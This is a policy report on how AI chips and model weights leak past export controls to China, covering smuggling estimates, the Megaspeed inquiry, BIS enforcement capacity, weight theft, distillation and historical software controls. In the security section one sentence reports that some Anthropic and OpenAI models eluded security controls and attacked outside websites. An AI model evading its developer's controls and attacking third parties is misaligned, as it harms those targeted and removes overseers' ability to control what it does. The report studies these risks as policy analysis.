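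The penalty was twice the value of the sales, the legal maximum. If the company earned its usual gross margin of about 48%, its gross profit on the sales was roughly $60 million. At that profit, the deterrence condition implies that a penalty this large would deter such sales once the chance of punishment reached about 19%. The penalty came more than three years after the last shipment, too late to prevent those sales, but it may deter other established toolmakers.

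### The chips TSMC made for a Huawei-linked customer

Huawei has been unable to order advanced chips from TSMC lawfully since 2020, when the United States extended its controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC chip inside. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, came under suspicion because it had ordered a matching chip from TSMC. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and notified the American and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

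Huawei obtained enough from TSMC in 2024 to make the equivalent of about 1.5 million advanced chips, according to Citizen Portal's summary of a speaker's remarks on export enforcement. Huawei's processors are weaker than Nvidia's best, so this number is not directly comparable with estimates of smuggled Nvidia chips, but it suggests that one deceived manufacturer may have supplied as much as a whole network of smugglers.

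Better customs inspections would probably not have helped, because the shipments had an apparently legitimate buyer. TSMC was in a better position than customs inspectors to ask why a company known for much smaller orders wanted so many AI chips. Taiwan belongs to none of the supplier regimes, but it has its own export controls and depends heavily on American support. In June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese companies now need their government's permission to supply either.

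### Smuggled, licensed and rented chips

Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips that they have bought with an American licence or rented in another country. Only smuggling is leakage, but news reports often treat licensed sales and renting, too, as signs that the controls are failing.

In November 2026, a House committee disclosed that the Commerce Department had approved the export of 879,000 Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. That was about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to ship. The approvals included 272,000 chips for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

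An H200 has about the same processing speed as the older H100, so 879,000 H200s would have more computing power than all the chips smuggled through 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimate (discussed below). Legis1 puts the approved H200 licences at roughly $10 billion, but Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that shipments so far were very small. Nvidia has since said that it stopped shipping the H200 to China.

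Under a January 2026 rule, BIS reviews these licence applications case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), applicants must show, among other things, that the sale will not reduce the supply available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product. After a licensed sale, the buyer could still pass the chips to someone whom BIS would have refused.

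Renting a chip does not require bringing it into China. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to train AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Until a November 2026 rule began to restrict such rentals, they were generally lawful if the customer was not on a sanctions list and the work was not for a forbidden use.

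The practice may be common. *Behind Malaysia’s Data Centre Boom* argues that counts of large American and Chinese cloud companies understate China's presence in Malaysia, because many Chinese workloads run in shared facilities where tenants install their own servers. According to MeriTalk, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Malaysian customs could stop all server smuggling without affecting this practice.

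### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

The most detailed public estimate of AI chip smuggling to China comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI. It estimates, with 90% confidence, that chips with the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s reached China illegally through the end of 2025. The median estimate is equivalent to 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of China's total computing power and 3% of the world's.

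Epoch AI combines two models, one based on chips leaving lawful supply chains and the other on chips for sale inside China. It does not subtract China's lawful chips from the country's total stock.

For the diversion model, the researchers collected alleged smuggling cases from indictments and news investigations. The cases involve about 282,000 H100 equivalents in total. The researchers discounted this total for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that may never have reached China, then adjusted it for undetected smuggling. Their median assumption is that investigators and journalists have found a quarter of all the smuggling.

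This assumption has a large effect on the result. If 130,000 H100 equivalents remain after the discounts, the total smuggled is 520,000 if they represent 25% of all smuggling, 1.3 million if they represent 10%, and about 163,000 if they represent 80%. There is little direct evidence for any of these rates. Epoch AI based its choice partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it gives the upper end of its range as 80% in the main text but 60% in a note.

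The case evidence is also concentrated. Two cases account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100 equivalents, or 89%:

- American prosecutors allege that people at the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. The indictment explicitly states that servers worth $510 million reached China, though other passages suggest a much larger amount.
- Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none of the other 50,000.

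The resale model multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The model then adds chips that buyers import without going through these vendors. Vendors are easier to find than one might expect, because they need to attract customers and reselling the chips is legal in China.

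| Epoch AI's model | Median, in H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between the two models is encouraging, but they are not fully independent, because they use some of the same cases and both depend heavily on what journalists could find. Averaging random draws from the two also makes the combined range narrower than either original range. That is reasonable if their errors are unrelated, but if both models share a mistake, the true uncertainty is wider.

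Other estimates provide less confirmation than they seem to. The American think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Its model gave an estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk built a cumulative estimate of 452,000 H100 equivalents from that figure, and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS method for its resale model, so all three estimates could share the same error.

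Epoch AI estimates that smuggled computing power tripled from 159,000 H100 equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, while the number of smuggled chips rose by only about two-thirds, because smugglers were moving more powerful chips. The H20 restriction probably encouraged smuggling by cutting off a lawful alternative. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion of AI chips entered China illegally in the three months after the restriction began.

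### What trade data add

Customs records can provide evidence of smuggling independent of indictments. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. Exporters in Malaysia may have good reason to mislabel the servers, but importers in China have little reason to hide them because they are legal to own there.

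If the missing $3.2 billion bought as much computing power per dollar as the Supermicro servers, it paid for about 180,000 H100 equivalents, or 27% of Epoch AI's median estimate. That share is plausible for one route among several. But the gap may also arise because the two countries record the same lawful trade differently. Malaysia may not count goods in transit as its own exports, for example, and the tariff code for servers includes many that need no licence.

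Records of individual shipments and purchases are easier to verify than broader estimates, but they account for far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Intermediaries had often hidden the chips inside larger contracts. These records confirm that the routes exist but cover too few chips to confirm an estimate in the hundreds of thousands.

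### Five jurisdictions compared

Singapore, Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates, Taiwan and the United States make or handle large numbers of AI chips. The table compares them on the factors central to the three views.

| | Supplier regimes | Peddling Peril Index | Exposure | National rule on AI chips for China | Known prosecutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | None | 5th | Billing centre for Nvidia's customers | No equivalent to the American rule | Three men charged with fraud in 2025 |
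| Malaysia | None | 40th | Fast-growing data-centre industry | Permits for American AI chips since July 2025 | None known |
| United Arab Emirates | None | 36th | Large planned data centres | No known equivalent | None known |
| Taiwan | None | Under half the enforcement points | Makes most advanced AI chips | Huawei and SMIC listed in 2025 | None known over the Huawei order |
| United States | All four | Over 1,000 of 1,300 points | Received 72% of AI computing power since 2022 | Wrote the control | 17 defendants in six investigations |

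Neither membership nor the index explains where the largest cases occurred. Singapore ranks 35 places above Malaysia on the index, yet companies in both countries feature in the biggest investigations. Singapore's high score for nuclear-related controls does not mean it will enforce an American rule on chips.

Nvidia attributed 18% of its fiscal 2025 revenue to customers billed in Singapore, but said that shipments there made up less than 2%. A Singapore company can therefore buy servers that never enter the country, and Singapore's customs officers may have nothing to inspect.

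Singapore's government has said that it is not legally obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but in February 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with deceiving suppliers about where servers would end up. The case involved servers worth about $390 million. Because the charge was fraud, the prosecutors did not need to rely on the American export control. Singapore was evidently willing to bring the case to protect its reputation as a place to do business, but not to adopt the control.

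Tighter enforcement in Singapore seems to have moved some business elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* describes a Chinese company that first used a Singapore subsidiary to rent computing power in Malaysia. As Singapore clamped down, the Malaysian data centre asked the customer to register a local company instead. The rental was lawful, but a smuggler could also respond to a crackdown by registering a company in another country.

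Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, compared with $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Much of this could have been for lawful data centres, and some buyers were hurrying to buy before a planned American licensing rule could take effect.

That month, Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips and that the trade minister had formed a task force. In June, The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025) observed that Malaysia still did not regulate servers or AI training services as dual-use technology. In July, the government began requiring permits and at least 30 days' notice for the export, transshipment and transit of American AI chips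 under its Strategic Trade Act. Because the Act was already in place, the government could use existing capacity once it wanted to control the chips.

It is too early to know how much the permits reduced smuggling. Epoch AI's published trade gap covers 2024 and 2025 together, so it does not separate the months before the permit rule from those after it. If the monthly gap fell after July 2025 and other countries' shipments to China did not rise, that would be good evidence that the rule worked.

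The Emirates rank close to Malaysia in the index but do not appear in Epoch AI's list of major diversion cases. One possible reason is that, from 2023, American exporters needed a licence to ship chips to the Emirates but not to most buyers in Malaysia. BIS could question the buyer before the chips left, and its slow approvals limited the number of chips that could be diverted. The Emirati government also had a strong interest in protecting its access to future supplies. But diversion could also have gone undetected, and American officials have long worried about Emirati companies' ties to China.

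The United States has since relaxed its controls on the Emirates. In late 2025 it approved tens of thousands of advanced chips for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, worth an estimated $1 billion, according to a letter from Democratic lawmakers reported in Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised BIS for then giving the Emirati company G42 access to advanced chips without licences. The Emirates' treaty memberships stayed the same, so they will not explain any increase in diversion after the controls were relaxed.

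### Smuggling from inside the United States

Smugglers obtained some of the chips in the United States, the country that wrote the control. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. One participant was Hao Global, a company near Houston whose owner had pleaded guilty in October. The network bought the chips through companies posing as ordinary American customers. In one part of the scheme, warehouse workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company, and the export papers described the goods as ordinary computer parts.

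A purchase inside the United States needs no export licence, so the sale did not alert BIS to the buyer. Neither American membership of every regime nor good licensing officers helped at this stage. Investigators still caught the network and seized more than $50 million of chips and cash, which supports a limited version of the enforcement view. Epoch AI attributes to Hao Global 1,776 H100s that probably reached China.

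If 660,000 H100 equivalents are 3% of the world total, the world has about 22 million, and a 72% share for the United States would be about 16 million. The Hao Global chips are then about one in 9,000 of those in the country. The true American leakage rate must be higher, because this is only one detected case, but matching the rate of a small hub with several large diversions would require a great deal of undiscovered smuggling.

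American policy on the same goods was inconsistent. The Justice Department called the smuggled chips "the building blocks of AI superiority", according to a letter from members of Congress on Rep. Amo's website. On the day the department announced the operation, Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. Forkast calls the result a dual-track policy, in which the Commerce Department issues licences while Congress considers a bill that would let it block the sales.

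### What BIS has to work with

David Peters, head of enforcement at BIS, told a congressional hearing in February 2026, "Simply put, yes, there is chip smuggling". A lawmaker at the hearing said that BIS had only 11 export control officers abroad. Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push* reports this figure and puts the bureau's funding at about $191 million.

Those figures describe 2025 better than 2026. Easterling (2026), in *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase For FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement*, reports that BIS has a budget of $235 million for fiscal 2026 and has requested $450 million for 2027. Kessler's July testimony breaks down the enforcement part.

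| Enforcement at BIS | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials stationed abroad | 25 | 65 |

The increase from 11 to 25 people abroad may be partly due to a change in who is counted, since Kessler refers to enforcement officials, not specifically export control officers. According to a draft amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026), the officers conducted more than 1,400 end-use checks in 60 countries in fiscal 2024. With 11 officers, that would be about 127 checks each, on all kinds of controlled goods. The servers in the Supermicro case alone were worth about 20 times the bureau's annual enforcement budget.

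More inspections will not help much if smugglers can fool the inspectors. In congressional testimony, Allen cites an investigation by The Information which found that smugglers expecting an inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines. An inspector who only compared labels with an invoice would miss the substitution. Unannounced inspections that test whether the machines contain working chips of the right model would be more reliable.

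Kessler cites monetary penalties as a different measure of progress, reporting that they rose more than 18-fold, from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But the 2024 total was unusually low. In 2023, BIS imposed a single $300 million penalty on Seagate for selling hard drives to Huawei. One or two settlements can determine a year's total, so the increase is weak evidence that a typical smuggler now faces a greater risk.

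The number of companies on the Entity List depends more on political decisions than on staffing. BIS added more than 460 entries in both 2022 and 2023, but none between 9 October 2025 and late November 2026. Warren's letter cites a Reuters report that the bureau had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks. The freeze followed a trade truce with China, under which the United States also suspended its rule on affiliates of listed companies. A staff shortage could slow new listings but would hardly stop them for more than a year.

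### The Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed began as a spinoff from a Chinese gaming business and became one of the largest buyers of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Its ownership mattered because exporters could send chips without a licence to an independent Singapore company, but not to a subsidiary of a Chinese company. C4ADS found that Megaspeed had a complicated set of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American export controls.

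In November 2026, the US government published an unusually detailed timeline of its inquiry. The table combines this timeline, as given in The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), with later events.

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation into possible diversion |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
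| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singapore officers inspect Megaspeed and interview its chief executive. Nvidia puts the company on its "no sell" list |
| After June 2025 | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |
| 16 November 2026 | The two departments publish their timeline and announce no charges |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List |

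The listing came at least 22 months after the investigation began and about 17 months after the inspection. No charges against Megaspeed had become public by late November 2026. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the Alibaba unit BIS listed at the same time has also denied diverting restricted chips.

Limited capacity may explain some of the wait before the inspection, since investigators had to trace purchases across several countries, but it explains the delay afterwards less convincingly. BIS had the sales records it had requested and had visited the company with Singapore's cooperation. It didn't need a conviction to list the company, only a sufficient risk, and the eventual notice cited a "significant risk" of diversion.

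The timing suggests that willingness was the main constraint. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that BIS acted about two weeks after the case became a political scandal, and after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained publicly about the lack of a listing. The bureau's budget and overseas staff had not grown in those two weeks.

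The government may have had better reasons to wait. Criminal investigators sometimes avoid alarming a suspect or revealing what they know, though Megaspeed knew about the inquiry once officers had interviewed its chief executive. Officials may also have considered a listing less urgent after Nvidia stopped selling to the company. But Nvidia's decision did not bind server makers and resellers, and Epoch AI notes that Megaspeed had at least one other reported supplier. Nobody has published how many chips, if any, the company diverted while the government waited.

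Singapore had not adopted the American rule, but it gave American agents the access they needed for the inspection, which shows that a government can help enforce a control it has not adopted. Its cooperation helped produce information that the United States took 17 months to act on publicly, so in this case the state that issued the rule acted more slowly than the transit state.

Experts disagree about how much the listing adds. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that it would do little because BIS had omitted a footnote that usually extends such bans to chips made abroad. A BIS spokesman replied, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful wherever it was made. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* also considers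 the listing meaningful, since separate rules already cover advanced chips made abroad and BIS will now refuse licences for Megaspeed by default.

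## Model weights: controls without a treaty or a customs border

Nvidia counted fewer processors at Megaspeed's sites than the company had imported, so investigators could ask what had happened to the rest. That check does not work for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because copying them leaves the original in place.

A copy also costs almost nothing and crosses no customs post. Consider a model with 2 trillion weights, or parameters, one of the thresholds in a Chinese proposal described in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). If each parameter takes up one byte, the file is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. An ordinary fast connection carries a billion bits per second, so sending the file takes

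16 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 16,000 seconds,

or about 4.4 hours. A data-centre connection ten times as fast would need 27 minutes. The file would also fit on a portable drive.

Police can seize a smuggled server from its buyer, but if they find a drive with stolen weights, they cannot be sure that it holds the only copy.

A thief needs to copy a model's weights only once to get the whole model. Suppose smugglers make 20 attempts to move 100 chips each, and the authorities stop 95% of attempts. On average, 100 of the 2,000 chips get through. If thieves make 20 independent attempts to copy a model's weights and the developer stops each with 95% probability, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Even if the developer stops 99% of attempts, the chance is 18%.

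Two things limit the damage from stolen weights. A thief still needs many advanced chips to run a large model for many users, so chip controls restrict how the weights can be used. A stolen model also quickly loses much of its value as better models appear.

### The classification that BIS never enforced

BIS added model weights to its control list in January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The new classification, 4E091, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. About 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would take a month to perform that many.

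The control had large exceptions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that, even above the threshold, it did not cover published weights or closed models less powerful than the best published ones. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could export controlled weights to most destinations without a licence, but BIS planned strict security conditions for storing the most advanced American models abroad. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also made it a warning sign for cloud companies if certain foreign customers wanted help training a model that 4E091 would cover.

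The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply, according to GAO. Two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with regulation. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* describes complaints from chipmakers and from countries in the lower tiers, whose access to chips the rule would have limited. These objections concerned the chip provisions and the country tiers, and have little bearing on whether weights need protection.

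The formal repeal came 18 months later, when a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed both 4E091 and a related provision that extended American jurisdiction to some foreign-made models (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the new rule's statement that the old one "has never been enforced". The new rule mainly concerns remote access to chips, and BIS (2026) announced it without mentioning model weights.

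The classification existed for 22 months, but it provides no data on compliance because BIS never required anyone to apply for a licence or punished anyone for exporting without one.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The United States enforced an export control on two models without using 4E091. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5, then the company's newest models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it could not reliably sort customers by nationality.

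The company understood that the government was worried about a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. It considered the problem minor and the order unjustified, but obeyed. Commerce later eased the restriction, as Tech Policy Press reported. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

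It is unclear whether Commerce had the authority to do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that giving someone the weights probably counts as releasing controlled technology, but answering a customer's question probably does not. The customer sees only the answer, and BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, also considers weights the clearest fit for export control law. But he points out that the weights never leave the developer's servers when customers use a hosted model, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees.

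The order is good evidence that a government can quickly change the behaviour of a known company on its own territory, but not that it can stop a thief who ignores such letters.

### Theft and the developer's security

A model's capabilities can spread in three ways. Someone can steal the weights, the developer can publish them, or a competitor can train its own model on the first model's outputs (distillation). Only theft counts as leakage in this report, and only if a control covers the model. Since November 2026 no entry on the American list has covered weights as such, although stealing them is still a crime and catch-all controls may apply.

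No theft of the weights of a leading developer's current model has been publicly confirmed. In the closest recent case, an American jury in January 2026 convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. He began copying the files in May 2022, and Google did not discover this until around the end of 2023.

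A lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none happened, because developers may not notice a theft or may choose not to announce it. In 2024 the *New York Times* reported that an intruder had read messages on an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and that the company had told its staff but not the public or the FBI.

Customs officers can do little about this, so enforcement capacity here mainly means the developer's own security. In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defined five security levels by the attackers each should withstand.

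| RAND level | Attackers | Approximate budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in routine operations | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The same agencies in their highest-priority operations | Up to $1 billion |

RAND judged that the fifth level was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic cited this judgement in February 2026 to explain why one company could not promise such protection alone.

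Since May 2025, Anthropic has applied a security standard meant to stop most non-state attackers. The standard is close to RAND's third level but does not cover sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic does not claim it would stop a state that specifically targets the company. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends RAND's second to fourth levels, depending on what a model can do, but this recommendation does not show that the company has reached those levels. Outsiders cannot easily check either company's security.

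One of Anthropic's measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At a limit of 10 million bits per second, for example, the 2-terabyte file would take 18.5 days to send instead of 4.4 hours, which would give the company much more time to notice the transfer.

These systems are difficult to control even without an outside attacker. According to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Anthropic and OpenAI reported in the summer of 2026 that some of their models had eluded security controls and attacked outside websites. These incidents are a reason for caution about how well developers control what leaves their systems, although they were not thefts of weights.

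A government can improve developers' security by setting minimum requirements, warning developers about foreign intelligence operations and prosecuting insiders. The government's willingness to enforce controls matters less than usual for routine protection, because the developer already wants to keep its most valuable product from being stolen. But a developer may spend too little on security, because it pays the full cost while other people would suffer much of the harm from a theft.

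An agreement could help with extradition, or commit governments not to steal weights themselves. The United States and China made a similar commitment in September 2015, when they agreed not to steal trade secrets by computer for commercial advantage. The security company FireEye found that intrusions by China-based groups had fallen from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. However, the decline began in mid-2014, before the agreement, and FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected. A promise not to steal weights would be harder to keep than the 2015 one, because governments want weights for military as well as commercial reasons.

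### Open publication

Publishing model weights usually breaks no export control, and anyone can then download the model and run it on their own machines. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that users can remove a published model's safeguards and that the developer cannot recall the model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work, but only at the right points in the process.

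Open models are close behind closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) puts the gap in performance at about 15%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, and neither measures leakage, since a developer can also catch up through its own research.

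4E091 did not cover closed models that were weaker than the best open one. With open models three months behind, a new frontier model would have required an export licence for only about three months.

An agreement could in principle achieve most by restricting publication, because one developer who publishes can undo everyone else's restraint. Suppose five developers can each build a model with some dangerous capability, and each independently decides against publishing it with probability 0.8. The chance that none of them publishes is 0.8⁵, or 33%. An agreement that reliably bound four of them would raise this to 80%, and the remaining risk would come from the fifth.

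Such an agreement would have to include both the United States and China, and no existing regime includes both for this technology. China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Russia, which is a member, has frequently vetoed controls on technology relevant to its military since 2022, according to Mariani in *Export Controls Beyond Security*.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed unilateral restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies. The draft thresholds include 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten models, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). The Commerce Ministry cited the risk that hostile groups could use the technology to attack critical infrastructure.

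Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and exports involving open-source models could get automatic licences. But Alibaba has since withheld the weights of the latest version of its main Qwen model, though earlier Qwen models were among the world's most downloaded. The proposal and the chance to earn more from a closed model may both have influenced this decision. If the proposal was the reason, a government reduced the publication of weights without joining an agreement or finishing its own rule.

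### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The second model can acquire some of the first one's abilities without the developer having access to the first one's weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month.

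These numbers come from companies that want protection from Chinese competitors, and outsiders cannot check them. The numbers also do not measure how much the distilled models improved. A developer that distils another's model still needs its own chips, engineers and training methods, so distilling a model is not the same as receiving a copy of it.

A control on weights does not address distillation, because only the model's answers leave the developer's servers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Under such a law, a government could punish providers that knowingly served banned customers. The developer would still have to do most of the enforcement by checking customers' identities and closing suspicious accounts.

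An agreement could commit governments to investigate companies that open accounts under false names. But China's draft leaves ordinary online access to models outside its controls, and the Chinese government has little reason to punish its own companies for learning from American ones. American officials instead suggested retaliating with export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, according to Tech Policy Press. These restrictions might reduce the profit from distillation, but they could not retrieve models people had already downloaded.

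### Encryption software in the 1990s

Governments tried to control software exports long before anyone worried about model weights. In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption as a munition. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal authorities investigated him for three years, and prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, which the export rules did not cover.

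Large companies obeyed the same rules. Netscape, for example, sold a browser with strong encryption in the United States and one with much weaker encryption abroad. The rules therefore worked on companies that had products to sell and something to lose, but not on code that anyone could download.

Foreign supply also weakened the control. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. American companies complained that the control reduced their sales without keeping encryption from anyone, and the government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000.

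The courts were another obstacle. In a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code was constitutionally protected speech. Weights might get similar protection, but people do not write or read them as they do source code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled.

Frontier model weights are harder to reproduce than encryption software was. A good programmer could write an encryption program from published mathematics, whereas training a frontier model takes enormous computing power. Export controls could therefore restrict access to unpublished weights for longer than they restricted access to encryption, if the developer can prevent theft.

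### Wassenaar's entry on intrusion software

In 2013, Wassenaar's members agreed to control surveillance technology, including tools for intrusion software, which gets past a computer's defences to extract data or take control. The entry covered systems that create, deliver or operate such software, and the technology for developing it. Security researchers routinely send each other similar information across borders to repair flaws, which led to the objections that held up the American rule.

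Members revised the entry in December 2017 to exempt this work. The United States did not apply the controls until March 2022, more than eight years after agreeing to them and about seven years after the European Union and Japan applied them.

Governments also used the controls differently. Italy, a Wassenaar member, gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence and withdrew it in 2016, after leaked documents exposed the company's customers. Israel is not a member but has copied Wassenaar's lists into its own law. It licensed NSO Group to sell the Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists. These sales were lawful, so they were not leakage, and both governments apparently had the authority to refuse them.

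In May 2023 German prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers of the spyware company FinFisher with exporting surveillance software to Turkey without a licence. The product was intangible, but the company had a customer, a contract worth about €5 million and staff to deliver the software, all of which left records. Someone can secretly copy model weights without creating a contract or an invoice.

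### Whether these cases can test the three views

The evidence on model weights is too limited to support any claim about what predicts leakage. It consists of an American classification that nobody enforced, an order to one company and an unfinished Chinese rule. No international agreement covers weights, so members can't be compared with non-members, and no theft has been confirmed.

Even a perfect record would prove little with so few developers. Suppose ten of them went two years without a theft, and any theft would have become public. The true risk could still be as high as 14% per developer per year, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of no thefts.

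The two older controls support narrower conclusions. Member governments applied the intrusion-software entry at different times and in different ways. Enforcement worked better on companies with commercial products than on freely available code, and the same probably applies to weights. But there is no estimate of leakage for either control, and neither involved a file that a foreign intelligence service might spend $1 billion to steal.

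For better evidence, developers would have to report thefts and serious attempts to a government, at least in confidence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that since 16 October 2026 China has required exporters to register transfers of the technologies in the draft, including model weights, before making them. The register should show how much lawful trade in weights there is, but it will not record thefts.

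## What the findings imply for controls on AI chips

Stolen model weights are of limited use without advanced chips, so controls on chips would matter even if controls on weights failed. Governments that want fewer chips to reach banned buyers can try to change a transit country's alignment, capacity, willingness or exposure. The effect of changing one of these factors depends on the other three, so a measure that works well in one country may do almost nothing in another.

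### Capacity and willingness in the same hub

Take the hypothetical hub from the leakage model, where traffickers try to divert 10,000 of 100,000 chips.

| | Capacity | Willingness | Share intercepted | Chips leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.5 | 30% | 7,000 |
| More capacity | 0.8 | 0.5 | 40% | 6,000 |
| More willingness | 0.6 | 0.8 | 48% | 5,200 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 64% | 3,600 |

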